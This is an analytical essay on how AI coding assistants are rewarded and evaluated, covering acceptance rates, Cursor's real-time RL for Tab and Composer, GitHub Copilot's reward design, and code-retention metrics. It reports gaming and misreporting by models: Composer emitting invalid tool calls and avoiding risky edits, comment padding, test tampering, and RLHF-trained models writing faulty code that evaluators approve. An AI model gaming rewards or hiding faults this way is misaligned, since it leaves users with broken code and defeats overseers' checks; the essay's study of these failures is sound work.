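Hiding suggestions doesn't reduce the number of opportunities, so it can't raise characters per opportunity the way it raises an acceptance rate. The measure also depends on how quickly suggestions appear. When Codeium tested a model with 60% more parameters, the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points, but the model was so slow that developers often moved on before a suggestion appeared. Characters per opportunity fell until the company made the model faster.

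Codeium was selling a competing product, and Nick used the measure to argue that its rivals' acceptance rates were misleading. According to Nick, Copilot showed too few suggestions, and another tool, TabNine, kept them too short. Codeium scored 1.27 overall on the measure. Nick believed that the other tools scored lower but had no figures for their end-of-line suggestions, which made up most of Codeium's score.

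Vendors can game the measure, despite Nick's claim that nobody can. It rewards length, whether or not the extra text is useful. Suppose developers accept 30 suggestions of 40 characters each in 1,000 opportunities, for a score of 1.2. The vendor adds a 20-character comment to every suggestion, much as one of GitHub's models learned to do in training. Developers find the comments annoying, so they accept only 27 suggestions and delete the comments. The score rises by 35% to 1.62, but the developers keep 10% less code.

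Codeium left later edits and deletions out of the measure because it wanted to judge the assistant, not what developers did afterwards. It tracked those changes in a separate figure, the percentage of newly committed code that came from the assistant. That figure would exclude the deleted comments, but it wouldn't show whether the committed code later needed repair.

Rejected suggestions don't lower the score either, so it doesn't penalize a tool for interrupting constantly to get a few more acceptances. Nick concedes that the highest-scoring setting could have a terrible acceptance rate, and recommends giving up a little of the score for a higher rate because people enjoy accepting suggestions.

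A vendor can raise the acceptance rate by making predictions less often, as Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* acknowledges. Cognition, which took over Windsurf (formerly Codeium), therefore held the frequency of predictions constant when it developed its new model. It reports 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate. Showing fewer suggestions can't explain that gain, but padding could. Some users called a model too aggressive while others found the same model too timid, so Cognition added a setting that lets them choose how much the tool suggests.

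## Training coding models on accept and reject decisions

Vendors can use acceptances and rejections to retrain the model that writes the code, as well as to decide which suggestions to show. Cursor has described how it retrains its suggestion model, Tab, this way. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can collect many decisions without asking users for feedback.

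### How Cursor trains Tab

Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the user has a chance p of accepting a suggestion, showing it earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so Tab does better to show nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

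Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. The model varies its output at random, and training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low reward less likely. In standard notation, the update follows

∇J = average of [R × ∇ log π(action | code)]

where J is the average reward, R is the reward for one action, and π is the probability the model gives to that action for the code on the screen. An action is either a particular suggestion or showing nothing.

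The average must be over actions the current model takes, but logs from an older version contain a different mix of actions. If the old version usually offered a whole function, which most users rejected, and the new one usually offers a single line, the old logs would contain very little data on how users respond to single lines. They would therefore be of little use for improving the new version.

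Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can train the next one. It deploys the model, records which suggestions they accept or reject, updates the model with those results and deploys it again. Rolling out a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other companies train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

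Suggestions that Tab withholds produce no feedback, as with a filter. If the model comes to suggest too little for some kinds of code, only feedback on the occasional suggestions it still makes there can correct it.

Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more. Cursor's post doesn't give the full formula, and the 25% threshold is only an illustration.

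### What the reward leaves out

The simplified reward is the same for an accepted suggestion that works for years and one that fails the next day. As an invented example, suppose Tab can offer two versions of code that reads a settings file. The short version fails if the file is missing. The careful version handles a missing file, but it is longer and developers accept it less often.

| Per 100 times shown | Short version | Careful version |
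|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 40 |
| Total reward | 35 | 15 |
| Writing time saved, at 2 minutes per acceptance | 120 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Accepted copies that later need repair | 12 (20%) | 2 (5%) |
| Repair time, at 15 minutes each | 180 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Net time saved | −60 minutes | 50 minutes |

The short version earns more than twice the reward but costs developers an hour, while the careful version saves them 50 minutes. The careful version is the better choice whenever the average repair takes more than four minutes. (The few seconds developers spend on each rejected suggestion would barely change the result.)

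Training on this reward would push the model toward the short version. If a fault appears two weeks later, Cursor has already used the acceptance to update the model.

In this example the model offers code that people overrate. Training can also raise the reward in ways the vendor never intended. A model can learn to change what it shows, exploit how the vendor collects and scores the data, or get people to accept worse code.

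### Changing what the model shows

The simplified reward strongly favors splitting code into pieces. The six-line block described earlier had a 53% chance of being entirely right, while each line had a 90% chance. If developers accept only correct code, the average reward is 0.28 for the whole block and 0.65 for each line offered separately. The six separate lines therefore earn 3.9 in total, about 14 times as much as the block. This is presumably one reason why Cursor's real reward takes size into account.

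Deployed products change what they show to raise acceptance. GitHub has acknowledged that optimizing Copilot for acceptance could favor short, simple suggestions, and both companies have released models that made fewer suggestions and had higher acceptance rates. This counts as gaming the metric only if developers would have found the missing suggestions useful.

### Exploiting the data pipeline

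Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before releasing it. It also reports two cases in which Composer gained reward by exploiting flaws in this process.

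The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Cursor says Composer began to produce invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard task has a 20% chance of a +1 reward and an 80% chance of a −1 reward. Its average reward is −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. Training then makes genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, and broken calls can replace them even without being rewarded directly. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, but it does not explain how it noticed them.

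In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behavior.

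Both problems arose while Cursor was training Composer on responses from users of the deployed agent, so some customers probably encountered them. In both cases Composer avoided a penalty by not doing the work, much as Tab avoids one by showing no suggestion. Showing nothing is often the right choice for Tab, but a user who has given an agent a task wants it done.

### Winning approval from an automated grader

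In 2025, GitHub described a reinforcement learning method that rewarded Copilot's completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. It does not train the suggestion models directly on each acceptance. An early version of the method favored longer completions too strongly, and the model padded its code with comments. GitHub called this reward hacking and added guardrails that penalize unnecessary comments. It does not say how it noticed the problem or whether that version reached users.

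Comments are an easy way to make a completion longer because they seldom affect how the code runs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes an experiment that rewarded only code quality. The model produced empty code or comments, which scored well because they contained almost nothing to criticize. The review also cites work on language models more generally in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human feedback, which suggests that many graders mistake length for quality.

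Cursor has had trouble with comments too. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, during training, began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and occasionally adds rewards to discourage them.

GitHub encountered the problem again while training the model described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. The model can propose several edits in one response, and GitHub wanted it to do so more often. One version of the reward added 0.1 for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, if a language model judge scored the response at least 0.7 out of 1. It subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. Models trained with such bonuses learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments.

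| Median of nine models in each group | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per response | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Invalid edits | 0.73% | 0.56% |
| Acceptance rate predicted by an AI judge | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Rejection rate predicted by an AI judge | 21.6% | 23.0% |

The groups differed in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap. The predicted rejection rate was slightly better with the bonus. GitHub removed the bonus and left such trade-offs to the judge. It found the problem in offline tests, so there is no sign that users received these models.

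Developers' decisions still influence the final reward through the judge. GitHub compared the judge's verdicts with what developers had accepted and rejected, and had an AI agent revise the judge's instructions over 24 rounds to reduce the disagreements. Afterward, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer.

A judge tuned this way is less noisy than individual decisions and can also apply other standards. GitHub's judge has 14 criteria, and a separate check requires code that compiled before the edit to still compile afterward. But if developers regularly accept code with a certain kind of hidden fault, tuning a judge to match their decisions more closely may make it pass such code too.

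### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object if the agent doesn't do it. Cursor can then use each attempt to cheat to fix its training.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* supports part of this. It describes simulated tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a project and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of an external library. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools.

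Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and will then try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real use removes the difference between the training environment and the real one.

Automated tests are also easy to exploit. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that one of its models passed 28.57% of benchmark tasks by illegitimate means, such as finding the original fix or tampering with the tests. Better task selection and monitoring cut this to 0.56%. The team considers users the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and relatively hard to fool because they care whether the result is useful. But it also argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as models improve, which would include a reward based on users'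 reactions.

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor write that raising the reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Composer's clarifying questions show what can happen when it doesn't. Users could see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, but the reward kept reinforcing this until Cursor's staff noticed and intervened.

Ordinary usage figures can also miss visible faults. Two versions of GitHub's multi-edit model met the company's targets in offline tests and in an experiment with Copilot users. GitHub's staff then found that the models made suggestions too often, put new code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. GitHub didn't release either version and built new tests for such errors.

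Faults that users can't see at the time are a harder problem. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the undefined variable that Devin added to Firecrawl stayed there for 42 days. A developer who accepts such a fault and moves on to the next task gives the model a good score, and has no reason to complain until the program fails.

Cursor's measures of success have the same limitation. When it tested an updated Composer, more of the agent's edits persisted, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The simplest explanation is that the model had improved, but a model whose mistakes were harder to notice would also get fewer complaints. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose more broken features, but not security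 flaws that nobody tests for.

Users may also become less critical with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human pull requests fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned to give agents more suitable work, so the rise does not prove that they missed more faults. But a model trained on their approvals would receive more reward over time even if its code stayed the same.

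Some developers think polished code makes this worse. In the online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, one complained that senior engineers were "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". These individual opinions don't show how often it happens or whether training on approval causes it.

### Winning people's approval for wrong programs

The best-known experiment on that question is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, also makes the model's mistakes harder to spot. One of the two tasks was programming.

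Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests. The reward matched people's judgments nearly as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The problems had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

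The model was small, with seven billion parameters. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs it had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the evaluators judged wrongly | 31.3% | 45.7% |
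| Wrong programs the evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Overall, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

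After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while its wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests.

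Later work has cast doubt on how realistic the experiment was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the other task, answering questions about a long story, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the stories at all. When the researchers fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

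The programming task had milder problems. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. The critics did not rerun this task or any of the tests that used human evaluators, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the programming result.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with full correctness as the reward, and those models misled evaluators much less often. If the same length limits applied, they can't explain the whole effect. The weak reward probably contributed, but ten students judging an old, small model are too few to show how large the effect would be in a modern coding assistant. The programming result was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) when Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rates before and after training.

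Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback, but do not claim that it has happened in a coding assistant. None of the problems that GitHub and Cursor describe involves a model learning to write code with faults that users overlook.

That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Cursor could detect Composer's questions because the agent edited less code, and GitHub could see the extra comments. A model that became better at hiding faults would get more acceptances and fewer complaints, so it would look like an improvement in an ordinary A/B test. To find the problem, the vendor would have to test accepted code thoroughly or track that code until the faults appeared.

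## Using code retention as the reward instead

Tracking accepted code until its faults appear is slow, so vendors have begun by checking the file a little later and measuring how much of the suggestion remains. GitHub, Cursor and Cognition all report such figures, but most of them don't state how long the code had to last.

### What vendors count as retained

In 2025, GitHub reported that a new Copilot model had produced 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. GitHub doesn't say how long characters had to remain to count as retained, or whether the 20% is per suggestion, per developer or in total. If both figures are per suggestion shown, the average accepted suggestion left about 7% more characters in the file (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07), and the rest of the gain came from more acceptances.

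The source code of Visual Studio Code suggests how long the window might be. Microsoft's 2025 change *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core* tracks each accepted suggestion through later edits and logs how many of its characters remain after 30 seconds and after 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes. According to a comment in the code, this schedule "aligns with github inline completions", and Ziegler and colleagues used the first four intervals in 2022. If the 20% comes from this schedule, "retained" means still present after 15 minutes at most. GitHub describes the gain as more of each suggestion staying in the developer's final code, which a 15-minute check can't establish.

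Cursor's figure is even harder to interpret. When Jackson and colleagues tested an updated Composer on users, its edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often. They do not state the period, the original rate, the margin of error, or whether an edit still counts as persisting if the user changes part of it. An original rate of 80% would become 81.8% if the 2.28% is a relative increase, or 82.3% if it is an increase in percentage points.

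In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a related Cursor measure called Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code "after fixed intervals of time". They don't give the intervals. Keep Rate mixes acceptance with retention because it is a fraction of proposed changes rather than accepted ones.

Cognition's *SWE-1* likewise counts the lines per user per day that people accept and retain "over a fixed time", but doesn't say how long. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* defines its measure more precisely. At each commit, the company's editor counts the new bytes that came from accepted AI output and are still there (W) and the new bytes the developer typed (D). The score is 100 × W ÷ (W + D).

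These companies mostly use retention to compare products. GitHub optimizes Copilot for retained characters, among other things, but doesn't list them in the reward it describes for reinforcement learning. Heule and Katz use Keep Rate to test the software around the model. None of these accounts describes training a model directly on retention.

### The case for retention

Retention, like the "strong acceptance" rate in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, excludes suggestions that developers accept and then delete. It needs no extra labelling because developers produce the data as they work.

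Counting characters also removes most of the incentive to split code into pieces. In the six-line block, each line has a 90% chance of being right. If each line has 40 characters and the model offers the lines separately, a developer who accepts only the correct ones keeps an average of 216 characters (6 × 40 × 0.9). The average is the same if the model offers the whole block and the developer accepts it and retypes any wrong lines. Under the simplified accept-or-reject reward, the separate lines earned about 14 times as much as the whole block.

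An agent can still raise its persistence rate by skipping hard tasks. Suppose it edits code for 80 easy tasks, where 95% of edits persist, and 20 hard ones, where 50% persist, for an overall rate of 86%. If it asks a question instead of editing on five of the hard tasks, the rate rises to 87.9%, a relative gain of about 2.2%, although the agent has finished less work. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits during training. There is no evidence that this explains its 2.28% gain, and Cursor monitors how often Composer edits, but a persistence rate alone couldn't rule it out.

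### Four cases that retention misjudges

If an assistant writes a payment function that rounds refunds incorrectly and nobody opens the file for a year, the assistant gets the full retention reward, which is too high for faulty code. Such faults can last a long time. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the traceable issues they followed were still in the latest version of the code.

This error grows when developers read less. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Cursor also reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since January, and that the median pull request has more than doubled in size. People who don't read the code may still notice when the program fails, but they won't spot code that looks wrong and remove it. Retention could therefore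 rise even if the model doesn't improve.

The reward is too low when developers change good code. For example, a developer might rewrite half of a working function that emails receipts because the company wants to send text messages too. Rahman and colleagues classified 26.3% of changes to agents' code and 23.0% of changes to people's code as corrective, so roughly three-quarters of the changes in each group had some other purpose. A longer window includes more of these changes. If a model can get a reward of zero by showing nothing, as Tab can, a penalty for changed code would teach it to suggest less in files under active development.

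Padding makes the reward too high if nobody removes it. Suppose an assistant adds a 60-character comment to a 100-character function, and the comment only repeats what the code does. The developer leaves it in because it is harmless. If the reward counts retained characters, it is now 60% higher for the same function. This is a realistic risk, since GitHub had to penalize unnecessary comments after one of its models learned to pad code in training.

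Cognition argues that it can't game its percentage, because fewer, shorter or worse results would lower the number. But it acknowledges that documentation counts as code and that AI tends to write the bulky, routine parts. If the AI contributes 900 bytes and the developer 100, the score is 90%. If the AI then adds 1,000 bytes of documentation that nobody reads, the score rises to 95%.

Code in an abandoned file also gets too high a reward. A developer may ask an agent for a prototype, look at it once and never return, and every line will still be there a year later. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster*, takes the large share of Codex's pull requests in repositories without GitHub stars as a sign that people use Codex for personal and early-stage projects. A repository without stars may be in daily use, but an agent that people choose for throwaway work would have a misleadingly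 high retention rate.

Survival analysis does not correct for code that survives only because its file was abandoned. It allows for lines whose later history is unknown, but an abandoned file's history is complete and contains no changes. A vendor could count only files that someone has edited since, but that would give more weight to busy files, where developers often change good code.

The errors affect different code, so they don't cancel out. A model rewarded for retained characters would get the most reward for long code in files nobody edits and the least for code in an active project.

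### How long to wait

Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release 67 more versions while waiting two weeks to find out whether an edit had lasted, or 432 while waiting 90 days. The feedback would then be about a model replaced long ago, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old output makes the model more likely to overdo a behavior that has stopped helping.

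However, a short window may miss the differences that matter. In Rahman and colleagues' first study, the gap between agents' code and people's code appeared only after the first two weeks. Popescu and colleagues' less controlled comparison found a gap within three days, which would favor a shorter window. Both studies compared agents with people, and two versions of one model may differ less. Nobody has established how long the differences between versions take to appear.

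Longer tracking also requires a link between the editor and Git. Visual Studio Code has a "longterm" tracker that records which text came from AI, but in Microsoft's code change it restarts whenever the developer commits or switches branches, and every ten hours regardless. Cognition could not follow code across sessions either. It argued that developers would abandon the tool if they often had to delete committed AI code, and had heard anecdotally that such deletions were very rare. That argument works best for problems users can see and blame on the tool, because a developer who repairs a fault months later may not know that an assistant wrote the code.

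### How many suggestions it takes

Rare outcomes also need a lot of data. Suppose a vendor randomly assigns developers to an old or a new model, and projects revert 1% of the old model's accepted suggestions. (This is an assumption, since nobody has published the rate for inline suggestions. It is close to the revert rate for Claude Code's commits in open-source projects.) The vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The standard approximation for the number needed per model is

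n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates for the two models. The 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates: (1.96 + 0.84)².

| Outcome | Old model | New model | Needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts the suggestion | 30% | 33% | 3,800 shown |
| Project reverts the accepted code | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 accepted |
| Project reverts the accepted code | 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 accepted |

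Detecting a 10% relative change in the revert rate takes about 39 times as many suggestions as detecting the same relative change in the acceptance rate. The formula also treats each suggestion as independent, which is unrealistic because a revert usually removes a whole change. If each pull request contains 20 accepted suggestions and projects revert them all together, the vendor needs 148,000 pull requests per model, or nearly 3 million accepted suggestions. Developers averaged 504 acceptances in four weeks in 2022, so the vendor would need about 5,900 developers per model for four weeks, plus the time reverts take to appear.

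GitHub or Cursor could run a test that large, but not every five hours. Training on reverts would be even harder, because 99 of every 100 accepted suggestions would receive the same reward. Even with its current, faster feedback, Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

### Tests, verified fixes and mixtures

Retention is one of several rewards a vendor could use instead of acceptance. The ratings below are rough and assume the vendor checks retention within minutes or hours.

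| Reward | Speed | Cost | Hidden faults covered | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Minutes to hours | Low | Those the developer notices soon | Padding, avoiding hard tasks, faults that are hard to see |
| Tests run at suggestion time | Seconds to minutes | Moderate, or high if someone must write the tests | Those the tests check for | Tampering with tests, or handling only the tested cases |
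| Verified later fixes | Weeks to months | High | Those someone finds and repairs | Faults that are hard to find or trace |
| A mixture | Some feedback at once, some later | Highest | The most, if it includes tests | Harder, unless one signal can outweigh the others |

Tests can find a fault before anyone relies on the code. GitHub inserts the model's suggestions into projects with thorough tests and measures how often the result builds and passes. This works well offline, but a developer's own file may be half-written when a suggestion appears, and the project may have few tests. GitHub also found that the results don't always match what developers prefer, so it has a language model score the suggestions too. Cognition points out that there are many ways to make a feature work today but far fewer that developers can build on for years. Tests are poor at distinguishing code that lasts from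 code that only works now, and long-term retention might be a better measure.

Verified fixes are the most direct evidence of a fault, but someone has to read each candidate fix, because most later fixes to the same file repair something else. A time limit also excludes faults that are fixed later. The undefined variable in Firecrawl took 42 days to fix, so the 30-day window that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used would have excluded it. This measure also misses faults that nobody finds, since they never lead to a fix.

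When Cursor tests changes to its agent, it already pairs Keep Rate with a language model that reads the user's replies (Heule and Katz). A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably wasn't. The replies help identify faulty code that is still in the file because the user has asked the agent to repair it. But acceptance, retention and replies all depend on the same person noticing the problem. If that person misses a security flaw, all three signals will be favorable, so adding a test for such flaws would help more than another measure of the user's reaction.

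Adding a reward for passing tests to one for retention can still favor faulty code. If a suggestion scores 1 point for passing its tests and 0.01 for each retained character, a correct function of 120 characters scores 2.2, while a padded one of 250 characters that fails the tests scores 2.5, assuming the developer keeps both. If failing the tests instead reduces the whole reward to zero, extra length can't make up for a failure. Padding would still raise the reward for suggestions that pass, so the vendor would also need a penalty like GitHub's.

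Reverts and verified fixes come too late to guide each update, but a vendor could use them to check its faster reward. It could randomly assign two versions for a few weeks, then follow the code written in that period for several months while continuing to release new models. If the version that earned more reward also needed more repairs, the vendor would know that the reward was misleading. GitHub, Cursor and Cognition include no such comparison in the results they give for their retention measures.
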